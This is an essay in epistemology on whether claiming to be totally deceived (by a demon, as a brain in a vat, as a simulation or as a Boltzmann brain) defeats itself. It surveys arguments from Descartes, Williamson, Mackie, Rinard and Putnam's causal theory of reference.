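# Does the claim that one is totally deceived refute itself?

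## The claim of total deception and three ways it might defeat itself

According to a *total deception hypothesis*, all or nearly all of a person's beliefs about the world around them are false, or at any rate are not knowledge. The best-known examples involve evil demons and brains kept alive in vats. Philosophers have mostly used these hypotheses to argue for scepticism, the view that people know little or nothing about the world outside their own minds. One reply is that nobody needs evidence against such a hypothesis, because a person who says "I am totally deceived" defeats the claim by making it. How good this reply is depends largely on which deception the speaker has in mind and on what "defeats" means.

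### Four scenarios

Descartes (1641), in *Meditations on First Philosophy*, imagined a malignant demon who "has employed all his artifice to deceive me". In this scenario, the sky, the earth, colours and sounds are the demon's illusions, and Descartes has no hands, eyes or flesh, though he believes he does.

Descartes began with the more ordinary possibility that he was dreaming. But dreams are arguably less vivid and coherent than waking life, and a demon has powers that nobody can explain. Perhaps for these reasons, most philosophers now use a brain in a vat instead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*. The strictest version is what Thorpe and Wright call the classical vat scenario in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*. In it, you have always been and always will be a brain floating in nutrients, and a supercomputer feeds you experiences that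 fit perfectly with your mistaken idea of what you are. The world has only ever contained the brain, the vat and the computer, so the brain has never interacted with a tree, or with an ordinary brain or vat.

The simulated mind comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. A technologically mature civilisation could run detailed simulations of its forebears, and the simulated people would be conscious if the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Bostrom argues that unless almost no civilisations reach that stage, or almost none of those that do care to run such simulations, nearly all minds with experiences like ours are simulated. (Whether a simulated mind would be deceived about anything much is itself a disputed question.)

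Finally, a Boltzmann brain is a conscious configuration of matter that forms by random fluctuation, with apparent memories that record nothing. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) explains why cosmologists worry about them. Such a fluctuation is extremely improbable at any given place and time, but a universe that lasts much longer than $10^{10^{66}}$ years and keeps fluctuating could produce more Boltzmann brains than evolved observers.

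Nobody offers evidence for the demon or the vat; the sceptic only asks how you would rule them out. For the other two scenarios, people have argued from computing or cosmology that the chance of being in one may be considerable. The philosopher Elga (2025) sets out the cosmological reasoning in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*: a large enough universe contains countless random duplicates of you, so it seems that you should be about as confident that you are one of them as you are that the universe is that large. A hypothesis supported by evidence can lose that support, which opens it to an objection that does not apply to the demon.

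### What the sceptic needs

The standard sceptical argument takes three lines. Let *p* be any ordinary belief about your surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* gives a version about vats, which generalises to:

1. If I know that *p*, then I know that I am not deceived.
2. I do not know that I am not deceived.
3. So I do not know that *p*.

Line 1 gets its support from a principle called *closure*: someone who knows *p*, and knows that *p* entails *q*, is in a position to know *q*. Thorpe and Wright apply it to the belief that you are reading a philosophy paper. You know that if you are reading one, then you are not a brain in a vat, since the classical scenario contains no papers and nobody with eyes to read them. So if you know that you are reading a paper, closure puts you in a position to know that you are not a brain in a vat. Now run this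 backwards. If you are in no position to rule out the vat, then you don't know that you are reading a paper either. The same reasoning works for the belief that it is sunny or that there is milk in the fridge, and the sceptic concludes that you lack most of the knowledge you thought you had. (Strictly, closure delivers "in a position to know", so a careful sceptic would put those words into lines 1 and 2.)

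Some philosophers deny closure, though it looks close to undeniable. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* describes Robert Nozick's proposal that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. If you had lost your hands, say in a car accident, you would have noticed, so you can know that you have hands. If you were a brain in a vat, you would still believe that you were not, so you cannot know that you are not. On this view line 1 is false. But the view implies that a person can know that she has hands without knowing that she is not a handless brain in a vat, which strikes many people as absurd. Most epistemologists keep closure and look for the fault elsewhere.

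The definition of total deception includes the words "or are not knowledge" because a deceived person's beliefs can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* describes a demon who gives a disembodied victim the experience of having hands in front of her while dangling some unattached hands there. Her belief that there are hands there is true, but it is not knowledge. So *p* does not entail that she is undeceived, and closure applied to *p* alone no longer yields line 1. The sceptic can avoid this complication by sticking to scenarios in which the ordinary belief is false.

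The usual argument for line 2 is that the victim's experiences would be exactly like yours, so you cannot tell from your experiences which case you are in. Timothy Williamson rejects the underlying assumption that you and the victim have the same evidence. In his view, a person's evidence consists of what they know, and someone who really sees her hands knows more than a victim who only seems to see them, so she has more evidence.

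Line 2 is a claim about the limits of one's knowledge and does not assert that anyone is deceived. A person with a normal body, sitting in an ordinary kitchen, could consistently accept "I cannot know that I am not deceived". The sceptical argument does not use the further claim "I am deceived", which is about what the world is like and how one came by one's beliefs. Descartes saw this from the start. He writes that he need not show his opinions to be false, "a point, perhaps, which I shall never reach", since some ground for doubting each of them is enough. He later supposes that they *are* all false as a deliberate counterweight to habit, because his old opinions keep returning.

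A charge of self-refutation damages the sceptic's argument only if it shows either that one can know that one is *not* deceived, which would contradict line 2, or that the doubt has no intelligible content. Showing that no one can sensibly assert "I am deceived" is not enough, because the sceptic never asserted it.

### Three kinds of defeat

The thesis that all general statements are false is itself a general statement, so if it is true, it is false. A claim whose truth implies its falsity cannot be true, whether or not anyone thinks or says it. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a lifelong brain in a vat could not truly say that it was one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he put "we are brains in a vat" in the same class as the thesis about general statements.

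If a hypothesis of total deception implied its own falsity, anyone who could follow the reasoning would know that the hypothesis was false, and line 2 would be false too. But this holds only if one can know each step of the reasoning without already knowing that one is not deceived, and it is far from obvious that one can.

Charges of self-refutation also tend to rely on an unstated premise. The most extreme scepticism holds that suspending judgement is the only justified attitude to any proposition, including the sceptic's own thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no contradiction follows from this thesis alone. To get one, the critic has to add that whoever is committed to a proposition is also committed to thinking belief in it justified, and the extreme sceptic can suspend judgement about that too. The charge that a deception claim contradicts itself may also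 depend on an added premise, so it should be checked for one before it is accepted.

"I do not exist" fails for a different reason. The state of affairs it describes is not contradictory, since you did not exist before your birth and somebody else may one day say truly that you no longer exist. But the sentence cannot be true when you think it about yourself, because you must exist to think it. Jaakko Hintikka called such sentences "self-defeating". *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"* (1972) explains the label by the fact that uttering such a sentence is enough to show that it is false. J. L. Mackie used a separate term, "absolute self-refutation", for propositions that cannot be true however anyone presents them. *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* gives the example "John knows that John knows nothing".

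Some careless statements of total deception are false whenever anyone believes them. If I believe that all my beliefs about the world are false, and this is itself a belief about the world, then it applies to itself, so if it is true, it is false. The sceptic can easily avoid this by saying "nearly all" instead. The definition of a total deception hypothesis therefore leaves room for a few true beliefs, including, if necessary, the belief that one is deceived.

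If a better-stated hypothesis were false whenever someone thought it of himself, each thinker could dismiss it whenever the question came up. That would be enough to contradict line 2, again provided that the thinker could know that the hypothesis had this feature. It would not follow that the condition is impossible, or that nobody is in it. There might still be brains in vats that outsiders could correctly describe as such, but that could not think the same thing about themselves.

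Elga, expanding on a formulation of Carroll's, imagines someone who is confident that the time is 8:17 solely because a clock reads 8:17, and who then learns that the clock is broken and displays a random time. It would be unreasonable for this person to remain confident, yet the time may very well be 8:17. Learning that the clock is broken removes their only reason for picking 8:17 out of the 720 readings that a twelve-hour dial can show, but it isn't evidence that the time is something else.

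Philosophers call a claim *self-undermining* when accepting it removes your justification for accepting it. The clock example simplifies this slightly, since the news that the clock is broken comes from outside and does not follow from the belief that it is 8:17. A closer example is a screen that displays "this screen shows random sentences" to someone who has no other evidence. Carroll thinks that a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains is self-undermining. If you believe it because of physics you seem to remember learning, and it implies that your memories are probably random, then you have no justification left for believing it.

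If the objection succeeds, it proves that you have no good reason to accept the hypothesis, but it leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Carroll accepts this. He writes of a theory with this defect that "we can't say for sure that it is not true", and he recommends giving it a starting probability of zero, or very nearly zero, partly on pragmatic grounds. (Elga denies that the Boltzmann brain case is unstable at all.) Losing the evidence for a deception also does not give you evidence against it. The objection does not affect line 2 of the sceptical argument, and it does not apply to the demon or the classical vat, because the sceptic never claimed to have evidence for either.

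Arguments about simulated minds and Boltzmann brains deal in likelihoods, so assessing them requires degrees of confidence, not just belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. In Bostrom's example, 10 per cent of people carry a genetic sequence that has no outward signs. If you know this and have not been tested, your credence that you carry it should be 0.1. A *conditional credence* is your confidence in one proposition supposing that another is true, given by $Cr(A \mid B) = Cr(A \text{ and } B)/Cr(B)$ when $Cr(B)$ is not zero. Suppose you are unsure how common the sequence is, with credence 0.2 that 90 per cent of people carry it and 0.8 that only 10 per cent do. Your credence that you carry it is 0.9 on the supposition that it is common, but your overall credence is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. Similarly,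 someone can agree that she would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain if the universe were large enough, and still have very little confidence that she is one, because she doubts that the universe is that large.

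## Asserting, supposing and doubting that one is deceived

Suppose someone says in earnest, "I am totally deceived." The simplest objection is that she has no business saying it, whatever her situation:

1. You may assert something only if you know it.
2. If you are totally deceived, you do not know that you are.
3. So if you are totally deceived, you may not assert that you are.

If you are not totally deceived, it is also improper to assert that you are, because the claim is then false and nobody can know a falsehood. So the assertion is improper in both cases, and you can work this out without knowing which one applies.

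### What a speaker needs to know

Step 1 is a rule about flat statements, as opposed to guesses, jokes and suppositions. Its best-known defence is in Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). One point in its favour is that we challenge statements by asking "How do you know?", even when the speaker never mentioned knowledge. Lotteries also support it. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets, and the winner has been drawn but not announced. A friend with no inside information can say that your ticket almost certainly lost. But she should not tell you flatly that it lost, even though she would have a 999,999 in a million chance of being right, apparently because she doesn't know that it did.

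Some philosophers find this rule too strict and ask only that the speaker reasonably believe what she says. The weaker rule makes little difference in the demon and classical vat cases, since nobody has evidence for either. It could matter to someone who thinks physics has given her evidence that she is a Boltzmann brain.

Step 2 assumes that nobody reveals the deception to the victim. We don't need that assumption for the most extreme claim, "I know nothing about the world, not even this". Nobody can know it, because if I know it, it is true, and if it is true, I do not know it. But a total deception hypothesis allows for a few exceptions, and the victim's belief that she is deceived might be one of them. Suppose the scientist in charge of the vat feels guilty and makes a full confession appear in the victim's sky. If she believes it, she has arguably learned the truth from someone who knows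 it. The usual scenarios include no such confession, so we can grant the step.

The claim then resembles a kind of sentence that G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s: "It is raining but I do not believe it." This is absurd to say, yet both halves may well be true, and someone else can say the same thing about me without any oddity. The usual explanation is that by asserting the first half I present myself as believing it, and then I deny that I do. Now replace belief with knowledge: "It is raining but I do not know it." Write $p$ for "it is raining" and $Kp$ for "I know that it is raining". By the rule in step 1, I may assert the sentence only if I know both halves:

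$$K(p \wedge \neg Kp) \;\Rightarrow\; Kp \wedge K\neg Kp \;\Rightarrow\; Kp \wedge \neg Kp$$

The last step holds because whatever I know is true. This gives a contradiction, so I can never know the whole sentence and may never assert it. But many sentences of this form are true. If your house contains an even number of coins and you have never counted them, then "the number of coins here is even but I do not know it" is true of you now.

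J. L. Mackie's *Self-Refutation* (1964) helps to locate the fault. A person who says aloud "I am not speaking" refutes himself by speaking, but he could have written the same claim truthfully. Mackie's account of absolute self-refutation depends on phrases placed before a proposition, such as "it is true that" or "John knows that". As *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* explains, he calls a phrase "prefixable" if the original proposition entails the one formed by adding the phrase. "It is true that" is prefixable, so "there are no truths" cannot be true. If there were no truths, it would be true that there are none, and that would be a truth. "John knows that" is not prefixable, since grass can be green without John's knowing it.

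The objection to asserting total deception rules out only "I *know* that I am totally deceived". To rule out "I am totally deceived" as well, it would need the premise that if I were deceived I would know it, which no sceptic will grant. Mackie also describes a third case, "operational" self-refutation, in which the act of asserting a proposition commits the speaker to something the proposition denies. For example, to assert "I believe nothing" is to present it as something one believes. That may be a good reason never to assert it, but it would still be true of someone who had no beliefs.

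So a speaker can break the rule in step 1 and be right. The friend who tells you flatly that your ticket lost has almost certainly told you the truth. In the same way, the scientist beside the vat can say of its occupant "she is totally deceived", and it is hard to see how the occupant could make this false by saying it herself. (Putnam argues that her words could not mean what the scientist's do, but that is a claim about reference and not about assertion.)

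A silent belief that I am totally deceived also need not be false. It can be one of the few exceptions that the hypothesis allows, something like a correct guess. By contrast, if I believed "it is raining but I do not believe it", I would believe the first half, and that would make the second half false. One could extend step 1 to say that nobody should *believe* what she does not know, but then the believer would be at fault even if her belief were true.

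### Dreamed remarks and perfect illusions

Ludwig Wittgenstein makes a related objection about dreams in section 383 of *On Certainty*. He calls the argument "I may be dreaming" senseless. If I am dreaming, he says, then I am also dreaming this remark, and dreaming that its words have any meaning.

Someone who dreams that she signs a contract has not signed one, and perhaps someone who dreams that she says "I am dreaming" has not said anything either. In that case, any assertion of "I am dreaming" is false, because only someone who is awake can make it. But a dreamer is still dreaming even if she cannot assert that she is.

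Wittgenstein's remark about meaning is more ambitious. If words in dreams mean nothing, a person who knew that her words meant something could infer that she was awake, which the sceptic says she cannot know. But on Wittgenstein's own account a dreamer can dream that her words have meaning, so her impression that they do doesn't show that they do. The premise that words in dreams mean nothing is also doubtful. Lucid dreamers, who realise during a dream that they are dreaming, have signalled this to sleep researchers with eye movements agreed in advance. They seem to have thought, correctly, that they were dreaming, which would be impossible if Wittgenstein's remark were true.

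In the 1949 essay *Descartes' Evil Genius*, O. K. Bouwsma tried to show that a perfect deception would deceive nobody. The blog post *Bouwsma* (2019) quotes the story at length. An evil genius first replaces the world with paper, but a young man called Tom soon discovers the deception because he can tell paper from flowers. The genius then destroys everything, including the paper, and arranges for Tom to go on seeing, smelling and touching just as before. Tom believes he still admires the flowers on the table and kisses his girlfriend Milly. The genius is disappointed that nobody notices anything, and he starts whispering doubts to Tom.

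The genius explains himself by pointing to a mirror. The flowers in the mirror are a "thin" illusion, since Tom can see them but can't smell or touch them. The genius says the flowers in front of it are a "thick" illusion, which he can tell because he has an extra sense that detects nothing there. Tom is unimpressed, because he knows what an illusion is and the flowers in front of the mirror pass every test he has ever used. The genius may have destroyed whatever *he* calls flowers, but "there still are what we mean by flowers".

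If Tom is right, then "all this is an illusion" is true in the genius's language and false in his own. He can also answer the sceptic, because he can know that there are flowers on the table whether or not a genius is at work. Line 1 of the sceptical argument (if I know that *p*, then I know that I am not deceived) is therefore false.

Bouwsma's argument is weak where it assumes that Tom's words mean no more than his senses could check. A forged banknote that no bank could tell from a real one is still forged, because of where it came from. People also believe that flowers grow from seed and go on existing in the dark. Milly is a harder case for Bouwsma than the flowers. Tom presumably believes that she enjoys the kiss, which is not a belief about how she looks, sounds or feels to him. If nobody is there to enjoy it, he is badly deceived, however good the illusion is.

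Suppose Bouwsma is nevertheless right about the flowers. Avnur (2023), in *Veridicalism and Scepticism*, counts him among the philosophers who hold that a victim's ordinary beliefs would be true, and argues that this leaves the victim just as ignorant as before. She now doesn't know whether the table in front of her is a demon's idea, rather than whether there is a table at all, and she still doesn't know what is causing her experiences. I think this reply is right about the part of scepticism that worries people, although it concedes that the three-line argument fails as it stands.

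### Doubting without asserting

The sceptic can avoid the charge of improper assertion by asserting less. Sextus Empiricus, a physician who wrote in about AD 200 and is the main source for ancient scepticism, begins his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by saying that he does not insist that anything is as he describes it, but only reports how things appear to him at the time. His opponents objected that if a sceptic proves that there is no such thing as proof, he has produced a proof, and if he has not proved it, he has given no one a reason to listen.

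Sextus answered that the sceptic's arguments may remove themselves along with opinions, just as a purgative drug leaves the body with the harmful fluids it drives out. He also compared the sceptic to a man who climbs to a high place by a ladder and then kicks it away.

The ladder is the riskier image because it raises the question of what is holding the man up. If he ends up believing that there are no proofs, he can no longer give a reason for that belief. If he ends up with no opinion, he has no belief that needs support, and the argument has worked on him as the drug does. Sextus was aiming for this second outcome. He was writing about proof, but someone who wonders whether she is totally deceived can take the same approach and treat "perhaps I am" as a report of her own uncertainty.

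A modern sceptic usually asserts line 2, "I do not know that I am not deceived". By the rule about assertion, she has to know this. The scenarios take away her knowledge of her surroundings, but line 2 is about what she knows, and they do not obviously take away her ability to notice that she cannot rule out a possibility. So she can keep both the rule and her argument.

The sceptic can also defend herself by borrowing her opponent's beliefs. Her examples come from what we think we know about the world. "Scepticism is an offshoot of science", W. V. Quine wrote in 1975, in a passage that Maitzen (2014) quotes in *How not to Argue from Science to Skepticism*. A stick that looks bent in water makes us distrust our eyes only because we know that water doesn't bend sticks. Quine thought the sceptic could rely on such knowledge without contradicting herself, because assuming science in order to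 refute it is an ordinary *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that assumes a claim and derives its denial.

Let $S$ be the claim that we have the scientific knowledge we think we have. The sceptic needs only the conditional $S \rightarrow \neg S$, from which $\neg S$ follows, and she does not have to believe $S$ to use it. She can take some of her material from Quine's own account of science. Stroud (1984), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, says that Quine took it to be a scientific finding that we learn about objects only through their effects on our sensory surfaces, and that these effects never settle which theory of the world is true. Quine thought the reductio was a fair way to argue, but he did not think it succeeds, because he thought science could also explain how we get from such thin evidence to knowledge.

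The method has a limit, because the opponent may refuse any premise he never accepted. Maitzen (2010), in *A Dilemma for Skeptics*, uses this against arguments from dreaming. Moore had already asked how a sceptic could know that there are dreams, since "it may be that he is only dreaming that dreams have occurred". As Carol White and Thomas Gillespie pointed out, this remark defeats itself, because if he is dreaming that, at least one dream has occurred. Maitzen's version avoids the problem. The sceptic needs us to agree that vivid dreams have misled us, and also that we can never tell dreaming from waking. But if we could never tell, we could not have found out that dreams mislead us. She may reply that she is only borrowing common sense for a reductio. Maitzen answers that common sense includes the belief that we often can tell, so we can reject her second premise and still accept that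 dreams have misled us.

This seems a good reply to the argument from dreams. It is less effective against the vat scenario, where the philosopher stipulates that the two cases feel alike rather than inferring it from past experience. Maitzen says that in this case the sceptic has shown only that error is logically possible, which is harmless because we can know things without being infallible. He thinks there is nothing wrong with saying "I could have been mistaken, but I'm not". In his later paper he adds that his own non-existence is also logically possible, but he still knows that he exists.

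But he has excellent evidence that he exists. The sceptic claims that our evidence does not count against our being in a vat, which is a stronger claim than that we could be in one. Maitzen recognises this version of the argument and distrusts it, but to answer it he has to say what our evidence is and what it supports, and charging the sceptic with self-defeat does not do that.

Putnam made a different complaint about borrowing. The sceptic talks of computers, brains and electrical impulses, and the picture of the world that gives this talk its content is, he wrote, "simply stolen from our world picture". An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what he had in mind. Aristotle believed that the brain's function was to cool the blood. People had to discover that it is the centre of the nervous system, and someone who gave up all such discoveries would have no grounds for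 thinking that a brain in a vat could have experiences at all. (Gary Ebbs gives this thought a central place in his reading of Putnam's argument from reference.)

A sceptic who argues by reductio assumes our beliefs about the world for the sake of argument, and she may use them until she reaches her conclusion. Putnam's complaint does apply to someone who first gives up all her beliefs about the world and then says that, for all she knows, she is a brain in a vat. It also applies to the first sceptic after she has reached her conclusion. She can then no longer cite neuroscience to support the vat hypothesis, and has to fall back on a vaguer doubt, that her experiences have causes quite unlike anything she believes in.

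That doubt still seems intelligible. Stroud imagines a man who has spent his whole life in a locked room with a set of television screens. If the screens are his only source of information, he cannot know what is outside, but he can wonder about it without a theory of broadcasting. Stroud also finds "no substance" in the charge that scepticism distorts the meanings of the words that express it. The demon hypothesis is closer to this vaguer doubt than the vat hypothesis is, because it leaves the demon's powers unexplained.

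### When the doubt reaches memory

Putnam questions what the sceptic can describe, while Susanna Rinard, in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, asks whether the sceptic can still trust her own argument. Rinard's sceptic denies that we have either knowledge or *justified* beliefs about the world. She reasons that our evidence consists of how things appear, that these appearances fit the vat and the ordinary world equally well, and that neither hypothesis deserves more belief at the outset. She concludes, by closure, that most of our beliefs about our surroundings are unjustified.

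The same reasoning applies to the past. Suppose that the people who built your vat could run it for only one minute, so they filled your brain with false memories to make the minute convincing. Your apparent memories fit this story as well as an ordinary life. A sceptic who accepts the argument about tables and trees therefore has no good reason to reject it when it is applied to yesterday.

But long arguments depend on memory. By the end of one, you no longer have all the steps in mind, so you rely on seeming to remember that you checked them. Rinard imagines Candace, who works correctly through a long proof and then learns that she has taken a drug that often produces false memories. If she can't recall the steps, she should suspend judgement about the result. Anyone who doubts the whole past is in the same position with every long argument, including the one that led from the vat to this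 doubt. So the sceptic believes something while also believing that she is not rational to believe it.

Rinard thinks nobody can rationally hold this pair of beliefs. She compares the sceptic to Randall, who concludes that his evidence does not support the belief that the stock market will return at least 8 per cent a year. He believes it anyway and invests his savings. Randall does seem irrational, though a few philosophers defend people in something like his state of mind.

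Rinard considers the objection that a person with a larger mind could hold the whole argument in view at once. She would not be relying on memory and could accept the conclusion without any conflict, so perhaps we should believe what she would believe. Rinard replies that we would need another long argument to defer to her, and that argument would raise the same problem. That may be so, but the sceptic's reasoning would be the same in the larger mind and in ours, and only we would have to give it up. The reasoning is therefore self-undermining for people with limited attention, which leaves open whether its premises are true. Rinard accepts that she has not identified a false premise.

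Rinard argues that suspending judgement about scepticism is also irrational. If someone who suspends judgement believes that doing so is rational, they believe it because of a long argument, but they have suspended judgement about whether long arguments can justify anything. If they have no view about whether suspending is rational, they break a principle that Rinard calls Endorsement, which says that whatever attitude you take to a claim, you should believe that the attitude is rational. Rinard also argues that there is always some attitude that it is rational to take. Since she holds that believing scepticism and suspending judgement about it are both irrational, she concludes that we should believe scepticism is false.

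Satta, in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, offers the sceptic three replies. First, she can deny that we have knowledge but allow that we have justified beliefs, as many philosophers who set a very high standard for knowledge already do. She may then go on trusting her memory and reasoning. Second, she can say that she cares about rationality only as a means to true beliefs, and point out that Rinard has given her no evidence that scepticism is false. Third, she can reject Endorsement. On this view, suspended judgement is what remains when the evidence supports neither belief nor disbelief, and because it makes no claim about the world, it does not need the same support as a belief.

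The second reply is the least comfortable, because the sceptic must say "this is irrational, but my evidence supports it", and most people take a rational belief to be one that the evidence supports. The third reply is better. Rinard extends her principle from belief to suspended judgement mainly because a theory that treats all attitudes alike is simpler. That seems a weak reason to tell someone who has no idea whether a claim is true that she must disbelieve it.

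This form of the objection is strongest against someone who asserts that she is totally deceived. She may be right, but she always says more than she is entitled to. Someone who merely believes it may also be right, but she cannot know it unless there is a leak. If a long sceptical argument persuaded her, she has Rinard's problem as well. The doubter makes no claim about her surroundings, so the objection applies to her only if the disputed principle about suspended judgement is true. Even if she accepted that principle and became convinced that she ought to believe she knows things about the world, she still could not answer the sceptic's question of how she knows that she is not in a vat.

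## Putnam's argument that a lifelong brain in a vat could not say so

In the objections so far, a person in a vat can at least think that she is in one. Hilary Putnam denied this in the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He argued that a brain that had spent its whole life in a vat could produce the sentence "I am a brain in a vat", but that its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains and vats, so the sentence would not describe the brain's real situation.

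Putnam wanted to refute not only scepticism but also, more ambitiously, metaphysical realism. He defined this as the view that the world is a fixed totality of objects independent of any mind, that exactly one complete description of it is true, and that truth is some kind of match between words and things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the link between realism and the vat as follows. If realism is true, all our beliefs about the world could be false, however well justified they are, and in that case we could be brains in a vat. So if we could not be brains in a vat, realism is false. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, also takes realism to be the real target. Many self-described realists reject Putnam's definition, but one can judge the vat argument without settling that dispute.

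### Ants, spilt paint and apples

Putnam begins with an ant that crawls across sand and leaves a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never heard of him and isn't trying to depict anything. So looking like something is not enough to represent it. The same is true of words, which don't even look like what they stand for. If the ant's track had spelled "Churchill", it would not have named him either.

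A natural reply is that the ant lacks the right thoughts. A person who draws the same line meaning to show Churchill has made a picture of him, perhaps a bad one. On this view, marks on sand get their meaning from thoughts, and thoughts are about things by their own nature. Putnam calls this a "magical" theory of reference and complains that it credits thoughts with the power to be about things without explaining how they do it.

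He also offers a counterexample, set on a distant planet without trees, where spilt paint has accidentally formed a perfect likeness of a tree on a sheet of paper. An inhabitant who finds the sheet later has a mental image exactly like the one you have when you picture a tree. Putnam says that this is not an image of a tree, and that it represents only whatever strange object the picture shows. He then makes the same point about words. He could memorise a Japanese speech from the radio and run through it silently, with a feeling of understanding induced by hypnosis, and still not be thinking about anything the speech mentions. In a combination of the two cases, someone could have all the images and inner speech that you have when you think about trees, without thinking about trees.

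Putnam's last example concerns Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a human being and tries to tell which is which. Putnam asks whether a machine that passed would be referring to anything. His machine talks beautifully about the scenery of New England, but it has no sense organs or limbs, and its program could not use any. It could not recognise an apple in front of it, and if all apples ceased to exist it would go on talking about them exactly as before. When you say "I see an apple", an apple has usually prompted you, and when you say "I am going to buy some apples", you often come home with some. The machine's sentences have no such links to apples, so Putnam denies that they refer to apples.

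The point about vanished apples cannot be the whole explanation. You can refer to Genghis Khan, who died centuries ago, because you learned his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him. The machine's programmers have presumably eaten apples, so it may have inherited the word "apple" from them in a similar way. Putnam thinks this connection is too weak. A reader who disagrees about the machine can still accept the argument about the vat, because Putnam sets up the vat case so that no such connection exists.

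From these cases Putnam draws the premise now known as the *causal constraint*. You cannot refer to certain kinds of thing, such as trees, if you have had "no causal interaction at all" with them or with things in terms of which you could describe them. The final clause keeps the premise from being too strict. Nobody has encountered a unicorn, but we can describe one in terms of horses and horns, which people have encountered. Similarly, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier could refer to Neptune as the planet that was pulling Uranus off course before anyone had identified it through a telescope. Limiting the premise to "certain kinds" of thing also leaves room for reference to numbers, which do not seem to cause anything.

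### Twin Earth

The causal constraint is closely related to *semantic externalism*, the view that what a person's words refer to depends partly on the person's surroundings. Putnam's best-known argument for this view is in his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*.

Oscar lives on Earth. He does not know that water is H₂O, but he uses the word "water" competently and would take a chemist's word for what water is made of. Far away is Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that a different liquid fills its rivers and falls as rain. This liquid looks and tastes like water but has a quite different molecular structure, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. Oscar's counterpart, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Toscar, matches him in every internal respect and calls XYZ "water". Putnam judges that Oscar's word is true only of H₂O and Toscar's only of XYZ. Since the two men are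 the same on the inside, the difference must come from their surroundings. Putnam adds that their words already differed in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. (A human body is mostly water, so Toscar cannot be an exact physical copy of Oscar. One can avoid this problem by choosing a substance that neither man's body contains.)

Tyler Burge and others extended the conclusion from words to thoughts. On their view, Oscar believes that water is wet, while Toscar has a different belief about a different liquid. Putnam's argument about the vat requires something like this extension, because he claims that the brain cannot even *think* it is in a vat.

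John Searle rejected Putnam's judgement, replying that, on learning about XYZ, we could just as well let "water" cover any liquid with water's familiar properties. Otherwise we would have to say that Twin Earth has no real ice cream, since nothing there contains H₂O. But even if Putnam is right about Oscar and Toscar, the example shows only that the same word can refer to different things in different surroundings. Since Toscar has drunk XYZ all his life, the example doesn't show what a word refers to when the speaker has never encountered anything relevant. For that, Putnam relies on the examples of the spilt paint and the machine.

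### A vat with nobody outside it

Putnam now asks us to imagine that all human beings, and perhaps all sentient beings, have always been brains in a vat and always will be. Automatic machinery tends the brains and gives them a shared hallucination, so that their experiences are just like ours. Nobody built the machinery, which came into existence through "some kind of cosmic chance or coincidence".

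According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many refutations of Putnam's argument are mistaken because they overlook the details of this scenario.

The argument requires that the brains have always been in the vat. Someone whose brain was put into a vat last night has spent her life among trees, so her word "tree" still refers to trees, at least for a while, and she could truly say that she is a brain in a vat. Whether the brains will always stay there matters less to the argument, at least if a word's past causes determine what it refers to now.

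Putnam puts all sentient beings in the vat so that nobody outside can pass words on to the brains. If a scientist outside the vat talked to a brain through its inputs, the brain might pick up the word "tree" from him, much as you picked up the name "Genghis Khan" from other people.

A programmer would be a problem for Putnam's argument if she had modelled the simulated trees on real ones, even if she never spoke to the brains. A causal path would then run from real trees through her and her program to the brains' experiences, and it would remain after her death. If the machinery arose by chance, the brains' images of trees are no more causally connected to trees than the spilt paint is.

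The scenario contains no trees, but it does contain brains and a vat, and each brain depends on the vat for everything it does. Putnam argues that there is still no "special connection" between the word "vat" and vats. A brain could not say "vat" without the vat, but it could not say "cabbage" without it either, so this dependence is no more reason to think that "vat" refers to the vat than that "cabbage" does.

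### What the brain's words could mean

The language of a lifelong brain in a vat is known as *vat-English*. It sounds like English, but if the causal constraint is right, its words cannot refer to ordinary brains, vats or trees. That leaves open what they do refer to, though it would be odd if they referred to nothing, since the brains are conscious and intelligent.

Putnam suggests that "tree" in vat-English might refer to trees "in the image" (the trees that appear in the brain's hallucination), to the electrical impulses that cause the brain's tree experiences, or to the features of the program that produce those impulses. David Pears, reviewing *Reason, Truth and History* in the London Review of Books, describes versions of the first two, in which the words refer to types of nerve stimulation or to related phantoms in the brain's private world.

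The three candidates are stages in one process, in which a program feature produces impulses and the impulses produce an experience. Your own experiences of trees come from a similar process, which starts with a tree and runs through light and nerve impulses, and your word "tree" refers to the tree at the start. This comparison favours the program feature, although Putnam does not need to choose. The table shows what "I am a brain in a vat" means on each reading.

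| Speaker | What "I am a brain in a vat" means | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a body, speaking English | I am a brain in a vat | False |
| A lifelong brain whose words refer to things in the image | In the world that appears to me, I am a brain in a vat | False, because it appears to have a normal body |
| A lifelong brain whose words refer to impulses | I am receiving the impulses that cause experiences of being a brain in a vat | False, because its impulses cause experiences of having a body |
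| A lifelong brain whose words refer to program features | I am the kind of program feature that causes brain experiences, suitably related to the kind that causes vat experiences | False, because a brain is not a program feature |
| A lifelong brain whose words refer to nothing | Nothing | Not true |

The second row assumes that the hallucination never shows the brain as a brain in a vat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* says the program would not allow this, which follows from Putnam's stipulation that the brain's experiences are like ours. If a different program staged a scene in which the brain woke up in a vat, its sentence might be true in vat-English, but it would be true because of the staged scene and not because of the real vat.

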